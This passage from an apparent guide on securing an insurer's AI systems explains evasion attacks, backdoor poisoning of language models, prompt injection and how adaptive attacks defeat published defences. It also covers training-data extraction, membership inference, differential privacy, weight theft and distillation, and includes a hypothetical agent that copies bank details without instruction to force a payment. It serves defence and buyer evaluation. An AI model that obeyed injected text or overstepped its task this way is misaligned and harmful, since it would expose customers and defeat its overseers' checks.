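Let *x* be an input, *f*(*x*) the model's output for it, and *δ* the change that an attacker makes. An evasion attack succeeds if

‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* and *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *f*(*x*)

Here ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change, and *ε* (epsilon) is the largest size allowed. In other words, a change no larger than *ε* alters the output. A common measure of size is the largest change to any single feature (one of the numbers that make up the input).

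A simple example shows why such changes exist. Suppose the fraud model turns each photo into 1,000 brightness values between 0 and 1, multiplies each value by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results to get a score, and flags the photo if the score is above zero. The attacker may change each value by 0.1, which a person might barely notice. They darken the points with positive weights and brighten those with negative weights, so each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and all 1,000 changes lower it by 1.0. A photo that scored 0.8 now scores −0.2 and is not flagged.

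In general, a change of at most *ε* per feature can shift the score of a model like this by up to

*ε* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

where the *w*s are the weights. The shift grows with the number of features, so a model that combines many weak clues can be easy to fool even though no single clue matters much.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal this. If a bad camera randomly changed each value by 0.1 up or down, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only about 0.03. The attacker's changes are the same size but have about 30 times the effect because they all push the score in the same direction. An attacker can find such changes without seeing the weights by training a stand-in model on the real model's classifications, as researchers did with Kaspersky's malware detector.

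The definition suits photos, where the attacker wants a person to see nothing odd, better than it suits the login model. A thief can make a large change, such as waiting eight hours before logging in, as long as the stolen password still works. An attacker who writes to a chatbot can replace every word. In these cases, the threat model should list everything the attacker could change and still succeed, and a guarantee that covers only small changes is of little use.

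### Adversarial training and certified robustness

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks against itself. At each step, the computer takes a training example, searches for the change within *ε* that causes the most error, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed example. As a formula, it looks for the weights that minimise

average over the examples of [ the largest error for any *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* ]

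The search must be repeated throughout training because the worst change depends on the current weights. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Attacker Moves Second* that training on a fixed set of attacks fails quickly against new ones. Searching for attacks during training has produced real resistance, but only to the kinds of attack that the search covers. Even against those, adversarial training does not guarantee protection, because a better search might find a change that the training missed.

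It also increases computing time and reduces accuracy. If each search takes ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation. One way to make the fraud model more resistant is to use only 100 of the 1,000 brightness values, which cuts the largest possible shift from 1.0 to 0.1. But the model then loses any information about fraud in the other 900 values, so it makes more mistakes on unmanipulated photos.

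Certified robustness is a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the output for a particular input. For the simple fraud model, the limit is the photo's score divided by the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which is 10. A photo that scores 1.5 stays flagged as long as every value changes by less than 0.15. For a photo that scores 0.8, the limit is 0.08. Because the limit varies by photo, a supplier who calls a model "certified" should say what share of real inputs has a certificate and for what size of change.

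Exact proofs are usually too slow for large neural networks. A common alternative, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and a share *p* of all possible noisy copies would give the same answer, with *p* above one half, then no change shorter than

*σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

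can alter the result. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared parts, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) comes from the normal distribution: it is 2.33 when *p* is 99%. With *σ* = 0.25, the certified length is about 0.58.

This proof would not cover the attack on the fraud model. Changing 1,000 values by 0.1 each gives a length of 3.16, more than five times the certified limit. To cover that attack at the same level of agreement, the noise would need a standard deviation of 1.36, which is more than the whole range from black to white, and the model could hardly recognise a car. Smoothing is also slow, because the insurer would have to run the model on 300 noisy copies of a photo, and get the same answer every time, to be 95% confident that *p* is at least 99% (by the 3/*n* rule for trials without errors).

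### Poisoning the training data

In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the finished model misbehaves. If this makes the model worse at everything, its builders will probably notice. A backdoor is harder to spot because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and then does what the attacker chose. Ordinary tests do not contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass them all.

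In pretraining, developers train a language model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. They then train it further on smaller, selected datasets, for example to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Researchers used to assume that to manipulate a model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of its pretraining text, such as 0.1%. This requirement would have protected the largest models, because the attacker would have had to write too much text.

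Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). The larger models trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

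Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have had to write about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the later training of an existing model with 8 billion parameters, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. The backdoor made the model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. This result matters more to the insurer, which will never pretrain a language model but might train an existing one further on past chats, partly written by strangers.

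The study has important limits. Gibberish is easy to teach and does little harm, and a model with 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into a product. They did find that more training on clean data gradually weakened a different backdoor, which switched the model's language. Anthropic adds that attackers find it harder to get documents into a developer's dataset than to write them. Defenders also have an advantage because they can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has acted. The study shows that a large dataset does not by itself protect a model, but it does not show that anyone can take over a leading model with 250 web pages.

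A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) tested whether a more harmful backdoor would survive. The researchers poisoned the pretraining text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer, and the backdoor survived. In the largest model, one kind of trigger led the agent to issue the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 93% of test prompts, and another kind did so on about 10%. Without a trigger this almost never happened, and the agents did as well as clean ones on tests of ability. The attack worked better on larger models, although the largest was far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

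However, these results came from poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text, or about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues poisoned only 2,500 documents, the weaker trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, down from 20%, though they did only one training run for each amount. The two studies measured success differently, but together they suggest that planting a harmful action that survives later training takes much more poisoned data than planting gibberish.

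Poisoning a dataset can be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images, for about $60. That share amounts to 40,000 images. The collection is a list of web links, and whoever controls a linked address can replace the image after the list is published. Developers can prevent this by recording a digital fingerprint of each file when they check it and rejecting any file that no longer matches, though this also discards files changed for innocent reasons.

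Attackers can also manipulate a chatbot that looks up documents before answering, by planting documents for it to find. The same survey cites an attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time after researchers planted five documents for each question they targeted. The attack leaves the model's weights unchanged, and deleting the documents ends it, so it is not strictly training-data poisoning. To guard against it, the insurer should control who can add pages to the chatbot's library.

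### Finding and limiting poison

*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard defences against backdoors. Developers can find and remove training examples whose internal representations in the model are unusual. They can search the finished model for a small pattern that forces a particular output, which may be a trigger. While the model is in use, they can heavily alter a suspicious input, and if the output stays the same, a trigger may be controlling it. They can also remove the parts of the network that stay inactive on clean inputs, where a backdoor may be stored, and retrain the rest.

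Most buyers cannot use all of these methods, because they have never seen the training data. According to *ToxScreen* (2026), earlier work on detecting backdoors assumed knowledge that defenders would not have in practice, and nobody had studied defences under more realistic conditions. *ToxScreen* provides a public set of poisoned models for developing and testing better methods. Some of these models have unusual scores on tests of truthfulness or are easier to jailbreak, which might be a warning sign. But the agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned had normal scores on tests of ability, so good benchmark results do not show that a model is clean.

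The insurer has more control over the data it collects itself. It can record where each training example came from, keep the previous version of the model, and compare the new version with it on a trusted set of questions before switching. It can also limit how many examples any one customer contributes. The number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the dataset, so this limit should be a fixed number rather than a percentage, which would allow more examples as the dataset grows.

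### Why prompt injection arises

A language model receives all its input as one stream of text. Before the insurer's chatbot answers a question, its software joins the insurer's instructions, the customer's message and any documents it has looked up, with markers to show where each part begins. The model then predicts the next token from the whole stream. It gives some parts more authority than others, but this is a tendency learned in training, and no separate mechanism enforces it. If a garage's invoice contains a sentence worded as an instruction, the model may follow it.

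Engineers often compare this to SQL injection, an old attack on websites that use databases. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types into an SQL command, a visitor who types SQL can make the database do something else. Developers can reliably prevent this by having the website first send the command with a blank in it. The database interprets the command before the visitor's text fills the blank, so it treats that text as a value and never as a command.

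The comparison with SQL injection fails because a language model cannot separate instructions from data. SQL has a strict grammar, so the database can parse the command before it receives the visitor's text. A language model processes its instructions and an invoice it is asked to summarise in the same calculation, and it cannot summarise the invoice without letting it influence the output.

Legitimate documents also often contain instructions. A customer's letter might say "please send the payment to my new address", and a useful chatbot has to recognise that as a request. Whether it should act on the request depends on who wrote the letter and what that person is allowed to ask for, and it can't determine either from the wording alone.

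Researchers have tried to build an equivalent of the SQL repair. One defence, StruQ, puts instructions and data in separate parts of the prompt and trains the model to obey only the instruction part. Nasr and colleagues defeated it in every case they tested, mostly with text in the data part that imitated official instructions. They also defeated Spotlighting, which uses special markers to distinguish trusted text from the rest, in more than 95% of cases. Models may well get better at telling the parts apart, but this would only make attacks rarer, whereas the SQL repair rules them out. For an agent that can send emails or move money, the limits on its tools therefore matter as much as the model's resistance to attack.

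### Testing a defence with adaptive attacks

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used such attacks to retest 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had typically used a fixed list of old attacks, or automated attacks not adapted to the defence.

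The retest used automated programs that proposed an attack, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. More than 500 people also took part in an online contest to break some of the defences. The automated attacks had these results:

| Type of defence | Idea | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording (3 defences) | Mark or repeat the trusted instructions, or add a protective text | Above 95% |
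| Training on attacks (3) | Teach the model to resist examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filters (4) | Have a separate model block suspicious text | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| Hidden checks (2) | Run a secret test to see whether the text has changed the model's behaviour | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

Against one of the training-based defences, attacks from the fixed list succeeded 2% of the time and the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. The model and the defence were the same in both tests, so the 2% mostly reflected how weak the old attacks were.

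Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on different tasks, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. They also gave the attackers plenty of computing power and, for the filters, access to confidence scores. A stranger attacking the insurer's chatbot would have less computing power and information. But one of the hidden checks failed 76% of the time even when the attacking program had no information about it. On a set of cases that both people and a program attempted, the program succeeded in 69% and the people collectively succeeded in all of them.

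A success rate of 96% is the share of cases in which a persistent attacker eventually found something that worked, not the share of all malicious messages that get through. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful, because they are easy to install and stop careless attackers. But they found that adding more filters did not solve the problem. Many successful attacks looked like ordinary office messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many honest ones.

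Persistence matters even when a single attempt rarely works. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

If *q* is 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts and more than 99% within 500. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they may need fewer. A low success rate per attempt is reassuring only if something limits the number of attempts, such as locking an account after several blocked messages.

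The 12 defences date from 2025 or earlier, and newer products built on stronger models may resist attacks better. But their suppliers need to show this with adaptive tests, because the older defences also had excellent results on fixed lists. The 2026 work also focuses more on what happens after an attack gets through. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run than to try to guarantee clean training data. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continually monitoring and updating AI systems rather than securing them once. The proof is too general to show how often a particular filter fails, so the insurer still has to test the filter.

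### What a buyer should ask for

If a supplier offers the insurer a chatbot filter and says it blocks 99% of prompt injections, the insurer should ask how the supplier measured this. The table lists common kinds of evidence for this and other defences, and what to request instead.

| Supplier's evidence | What is missing | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks 99% of a public list of attacks | New attacks | A test by people who know how the filter works |
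| Testers made 200 attempts and none succeeded | Whether the testers were any good | The same testers' results with the filter switched off |
| An automated grader found no harmful outputs | The grader's own mistakes | People's verdicts on a sample of the outputs |
| The model is certified as robust | The size and kind of change covered | The share of real inputs covered, and the accuracy on honest ones |
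| The developer screens all training data | Poison that looks like ordinary text | A trial in which one team plants a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model and another team looks for it |

The most useful test uses the insurer's chatbot with its real instructions and connections, because a filter that works in a demonstration may fail there. The insurer can add an invented customer to a test copy of its database and challenge the testers to make the chatbot reveal that customer's claim. This gives a clear result without putting real customers' records at risk. The testers should not work for the supplier, should have full documentation of the filter, and should use both automated tools and attacks they devise themselves. Their report should state how many hours and attempts each success took.

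The insurer should use the same test to measure how often the filter blocks honest customers. If the chatbot receives 20,000 messages a day and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, 200 messages a day will go unanswered. A supplier can make almost any filter look strong by setting it to block more, so the insurer should judge the share of attacks blocked together with the share of honest messages blocked. The insurer should also fix the settings before the test and keep them afterwards.

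If the testers find nothing, the insurer has learned only that these people failed in the time they had. The 3/*n* rule does not apply here because it assumes that future attacks resemble the ones in the test, and a real attacker will look for one that does not. The contract should therefore let the insurer repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the filter or the model behind the chatbot, and at regular intervals in between, because attackers' methods improve.

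More often, skilled testers will get past the filter, and the insurer then has to decide whether it is still worth buying. A filter that raises the work needed from five minutes to three days will deter many attackers, and that may be enough if the worst outcome is a rude answer. If an attacker could see a stranger's medical claim, the database connection must also check who is asking, so that the claim stays private even when the filter fails.

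## Keeping training data and model weights from leaking

An insurer can protect the medical claims in its database by checking who is asking for them. If it has also trained its chatbot on old letters and chats, some of that text may be in the model's weights, where the check does not apply. People call this a "leak", but they also use the word for three other kinds of loss, and each of the four needs its own control.

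| Loss | Example at the insurer | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Staff give secrets to an outside chatbot | A claims handler pastes a medical report into a free chatbot to get a summary | An approved chatbot, and a contract on what its supplier may keep |
| A model repeats its training data | The insurer's chatbot writes out part of another customer's old letter | Leaving such text out of training, or limiting each record's influence |
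| An attacker infers that a record was in the training data | Someone learns that a neighbour's letter helped to train a model for cancer claims | Limiting each record's influence |
| Somebody takes or imitates the model | An intruder copies the weights, or a rival trains its own model on the answers | Access control for the weights, and monitoring of accounts for the answers |

An assistant that an attacker tricks into sending files out is a different problem, which depends on what the assistant can reach.

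When an insurer's claims handler submits a medical report to an outside supplier's chatbot, the report leaves the company, even if no model ever trains on it. The supplier may store it, and a thief or a careless employee there could expose it. If the supplier also trains on its users' chats, a later model may memorise it. A ban on chatbots is hard to enforce because they save so much time. The insurer will probably do better to provide one under a contract that forbids training on its text and sets a deletion date, and to block the others on company machines. Software that detects policy numbers before they leave the network can catch some of the remaining mistakes.

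### Memorisation and extraction

A language model has memorised a passage if its weights hold the passage in some form. Extraction means getting the model to write the passage out. A model can hold text that nobody manages to extract, as Cooper (2026) explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Researchers usually count a match as extraction only if it is at least 50 tokens (about 37 words) long, because a capable model can produce a shorter match by coincidence.

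Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues extracted training text from OpenAI's GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). They generated 600,000 passages with the model and looked for those to which it assigned unusually high probability. Probability alone was a poor guide, since GPT-2 also assigned high probability to the numbers from 1 to 100. They therefore compared it with a second measure, such as how far an ordinary compression program could shrink the text. A passage that was hard to compress but easy for GPT-2 to predict was a good candidate for memorised training data.

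Carlini and colleagues chose 1,800 of the ranked passages, searched the web for each, and had OpenAI check them against the training data. GPT-2 had memorised 604 of them. Of these, 46 named people who were not in the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. One passage contained the usernames of six people from a chat that appeared in a single training document. The harm was small because GPT-2 had trained only on public web pages, but the researchers expected the same attack to cause more harm if used on a model trained on private text.

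Training ChatGPT to behave as a chatbot made memorised training data harder to extract but did not remove it from the weights. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. ChatGPT repeated almost no training data in normal use, but they found a prompt that made it stop behaving like a chatbot and produce training data 150 times as often. OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so they checked the output against nine terabytes of public web text. They recovered more than 10,000 training examples for $200 in fees and estimated that a larger budget would yield over ten times as many. The prompt worked only on that model. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing.

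### What newer models repeat

Commercial chatbots could still repeat long texts in late summer 2025. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover 13 books from four chatbots, supplying only a short opening passage of each book. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Only Claude and GPT-4.1 needed a jailbreak first.

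These are the best single runs, with different settings for each model, so they can't be used to rank the companies. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. All four models are old, and their successors may behave differently. Famous books are also an extreme case, because copies and quotations of them appear across the web, and repetition makes memorisation more likely. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. A letter that the insurer trains on once is much less likely to leak than Harry Potter, though the GPT-2 usernames show that a model can also reproduce text from a single document.

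A match between a model's output and its training data proves memorisation only if the model does worse on text it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, using OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training data ends and 5,000 from after, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it continued the passage word for word.

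| Length of continuation | Passages in the training data | Passages written later |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

So about a quarter of the apparent memorisation at 10 tokens came from ordinary predictability. At 50 tokens almost none did, and the single match among the later passages turned out to have been in the training data.

Cooper and colleagues also distinguish what a model has memorised from what an attacker could realistically extract. By their test, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker making up to 100,000 attempts per passage would get only 12.3% of the book word for word. Some memorised passages are so unlikely to appear in any one attempt that an attacker making 1,000 attempts a second would need several times the age of the universe to extract them.

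Much of this work serves copyright lawsuits, where the measurements are disputed. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, another 2026 paper, reports that after some further training, commercial models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper accepts that further training can bring out memorised text, but objects that this figure counts matches of only five words, pooled from about 100 times as much output as the book contains. The prompts also included detailed summaries that could give away the wording. Cooper has helped write many of the competing studies, so he is defending a standard he helped set. But his objection is easy to check by running the same procedure on books published after the models' training ended.

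The 50-token standard suits books better than customer records, where a diagnosis may be one word. A random ten-digit policy number is also short, but a model has only a one in ten billion chance of guessing it, so the insurer can use such numbers to test its own chatbot. It invents 600 customers with random policy numbers, adds 300 of them to the training data and keeps the other 300 out. Testers try to make the model complete the numbers. If they recover none of the 300 in the training data, the 3/*n* rule puts the true recovery rate below about 1% for similar records and similar attacks. The insurer should include some of the invented customers ten times, because a real customer's number may appear in many letters.

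### Inferring who was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record, or a good guess at it, and wants to know whether the model trained on it. This matters when the record's presence in the dataset is a secret. If the insurer trains a model only on letters about cancer claims, anyone who can show that it trained on a neighbour's letter learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

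To find out whether a letter was in the training data of an insurer's model, the strongest attacks use reference models that the attacker trains, some with the letter and some without it. The attacker records how well each one predicts the letter's text. If the insurer's model predicts the text about as well as the reference models trained on it, the letter was probably in the training data.

For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to a billion parameters. They scored the attack by the chance that it rated a random training example as more likely to be training data than an unseen one, so 50% is guessing. When the target model was trained on its data only once, as is usual for large models, the score stayed below 70% at every model size. Training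 on the data twice raised the risk. Against one small model, the attack scored 62% after one pass over the data and 74% after two passes over half as much data.

Few attackers could afford to train this many models, so the average customer in a huge dataset has little to fear. The insurer has more reason to worry, because companies often train an existing model on several passes through a small set of their own documents, which is closer to the conditions that raised the risk. A low average risk can also hide a few unusual records that are easy to recognise. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the examples they could identify this way and those they could extract, so a chatbot that passes the policy-number test may still reveal who was in its training data. Withholding the model's word-by-word probabilities from users helps, because the attack relies on them.

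### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ by one record, *M* a training method with some randomness in it, and *S* any set of possible trained models. The method is differentially private if, for every such choice,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

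Here exp(*ε*) is about 2.718 raised to the power *ε*. This *ε* is unrelated to the one that limits the size of a change in an evasion attack. If *ε* is close to zero, training with a customer's letter gives nearly the same range of models as training without it, so nobody can learn much about the letter from the model. *δ* is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails, and should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records.

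Suppose *δ* is zero and an attacker thinks it equally likely that the letter was in the data or not. By Bayes' rule, looking at the model multiplies those odds by at most exp(*ε*), so the attacker's certainty can rise to at most

exp(*ε*) / (1 + exp(*ε*))

The table gives this ceiling, along with the ceiling for an attacker who starts out only 1% sure.

| *ε* | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
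|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 98% | 36% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

At an epsilon of 8, the mathematical guarantee therefore rules out almost nothing. Real attacks succeed far less often than the guarantee allows, and training at 8 may still stop them in practice, but the evidence for that protection comes from failed attacks, not from the guarantee. A supplier who says only that a model is "differentially private" has left out epsilon, which determines how strong the guarantee is.

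The buyer should also ask what counts as one record. If the insurer protects each letter at an epsilon of 1, a customer who wrote eight letters has a combined epsilon of 8. The insurer should therefore treat everything from one customer as a single record, which requires more noise for the same epsilon.

The usual method calculates how the weights should change to reduce the error on each training example. It caps the size of each change so that no single example has too much influence, then adds the changes together and adds random noise. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) raises the objection that this protects against someone who holds the weights, while users of a deployed chatbot see only its answers. On this view, the developer is defending against a stronger attacker than the real one. The objection is reasonable as long as the weights stay secret, but a thief who copied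 them could run extraction attacks without limits or filters.

### The cost in accuracy

Google's VaultGemma, released in 2025, is a language model trained with differential privacy from the start. It has a billion parameters, which made it the largest open model of its kind at its release, though it is tiny beside the leading commercial models. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report an epsilon of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They tested about a million training samples and detected no memorisation, while every earlier Gemma model showed some. Its scores, in per cent, were much lower than those of an ordinary model of the same size:

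| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues put private training about five years behind non-private training. Some of the gap probably comes from Gemma 3's newer design and training recipe. Private training is also less stable and needs more computation and much larger batches of examples, according to Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement.

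The insurer would more likely start from an ordinary model and use differential privacy only when training it further on the insurer's letters. The privacy guarantee would cover those letters but not whatever the model had already memorised. Sinha (2026) presented software for this kind of training in the talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*.

This cheaper approach can still make a model less accurate. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles it had never seen. They then had it write articles on the same subjects and measured the share of its claims that the originals supported. For articles about AI, the average was 37.7% with ordinary training, and 33.8% and 31.6% with differentially private training at epsilons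 of 16 and 8. It was 32.9% before any training on those articles, so at an epsilon of 8 the model gained no measurable accuracy. The model made up false facts in place of those it had failed to learn. The drop at 16 was not statistically significant for the AI articles. For science articles, the average fell by about 2.5 percentage points at both settings.

Differential privacy is a poor fit for a model that has to learn facts from its training text, because accuracy suffers even at settings where the guarantee is weak. The insurer's chatbot mainly needs to learn tone and procedure, which recur across thousands of past chats, and it can look up the facts about each customer. Differential privacy removes least from what many records have in common, so it should reduce the chatbot's performance less than it reduced GPT-J's.

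### Protecting the weights from theft

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model and any training data it memorised, and can remove its safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels based on which attackers a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
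| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

*Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 distinct methods of attack, according to a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Many of them have nothing to do with machine learning. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, lists bribery, extortion, getting an accomplice hired, tampering with suppliers' code and armed break-ins.

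Laboratories and researchers use the levels mainly as targets. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says that laboratories' actual levels are not public and offers only a personal estimate, so outsiders cannot tell how far a given laboratory is from SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in 2026, turns the top level into requirements for AI data centres. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extended the approach to knowledge of how to build models, which is harder to protect than a file of weights because an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation.

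Large model weights are harder to steal because they take a long time to copy over a slow connection. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each would fill a terabyte. If its servers could send out only one megabyte a second, copying it over the network would take more than 11 days, giving the SOC time to notice. The limit would barely affect customers, because a chatbot's answer is a few kilobytes of text. The limit doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a disk, so the laboratory also needs encrypted storage and few people with access. The processors must decrypt the weights to run the model, which can expose them, but some newer chips keep the decrypted copy inside protected hardware.

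If the insurer has trained a model further on customers' letters, it should protect the resulting weights as carefully as the letters.

### Imitating a model through its answers

A rival can also get much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. Laboratories routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use is disputed.

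In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 per account, so a simple limit on each account would not have stopped them. Sizov (2026) reports in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* that by September, Anthropic had seen almost 200 million exchanges in five campaigns and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba.

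That month the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) named six companies, including all four of these, in a joint advisory on the large-scale distillation of American models. The agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy. The evidence for that claim is weaker than the evidence that the campaigns took place. As EconoTimes notes in *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses.

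The agencies recommend that AI companies look for suspicious patterns of use, such as new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and share what they find with one another and with cloud providers. They also suggest subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful. However, honest customers flagged by mistake would also get worse answers without knowing why.

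Simple models are much easier to imitate. If the insurer's pricing model multiplies each of 20 facts about a driver by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant, a rival can work out the whole formula from only 21 well-chosen quotes, by solving 21 equations for 21 unknowns. Rounding the prices makes the copy less exact, and limiting the number of quotes per visitor slows the rival down. The insurer cannot prevent copying altogether, because it has to give prices to strangers to sell policies.

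### Where ordinary data security stops

Encryption, access control and logging protect letters, chat logs, training files and weights just as they protect payroll records. A claims handler who pastes a report into a free chatbot makes the same kind of mistake as one who emails it to the wrong company. An insurer with good data security already has much of the protection it needs, though people disagree about how much of the problem these standard practices solve.

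Access controls and encryption stop protecting records once a model has trained on them. An insurer's database can show a claims handler her own cases and hide the rest, but a model trained on all the cases cannot do this reliably, because every user queries the same weights. Encrypting the training file does not help either, since the model has to learn from the readable text. Unless the insurer has limited each record's influence on the model, it should give access only to people who are allowed to see the most sensitive record in the training data, which rules out a public chatbot.

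Deletion has the same difficulty. If a customer asks the insurer to erase her letters, it can remove them from the database, but this does not change a model already trained on them. The sure remedy is to retrain the model without them, so the insurer needs a list of which records went into which model. It can avoid most of this by leaving customers' records out of training and having the chatbot look up a customer's own file after checking who she is. Once a letter is deleted from that file, the chatbot can no longer use it in its next answer.

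## Limiting what an AI agent can do

Suppose the insurer has turned its chatbot into an agent that can change customers' details and pay small claims. The log shows that overnight the agent opened a customer's file, replaced the bank details and paid $400 into the new account. Three failures could have produced these entries, and each needs a different repair.

### Hijacking, misuse and uninstructed action

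An AI agent could wrongly change the bank details on a claim in several ways. An outsider could hijack the agent by hiding an instruction in a letter that it reads. A claims handler who is authorised to use the agent but not to change bank details could ask the agent, which has permission, to change them for him. The agent could also make the change without being asked. If its task was to clear unpaid claims and one payment kept bouncing, it might copy bank details from another file to get the payment through.

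| Failure | Source of the instruction | Control that addresses it most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | Material that the agent read | Keeping such material from choosing the agent's actions, and closing the ways data can leave |
| Misuse | An authorised user | Checking each action against that user's permissions as well as the agent's |
| Uninstructed action | Nobody | Narrow access, isolation and a fast way to stop the agent |

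A control for one failure may not prevent another. A filter that scans letters for hidden instructions will not catch the claims handler when he types his request openly. Checking the user's permissions stops the claims handler, but not an outsider who hijacks the agent while it works for someone authorised to use the data. Narrowing the agent's access limits the damage in all three cases.

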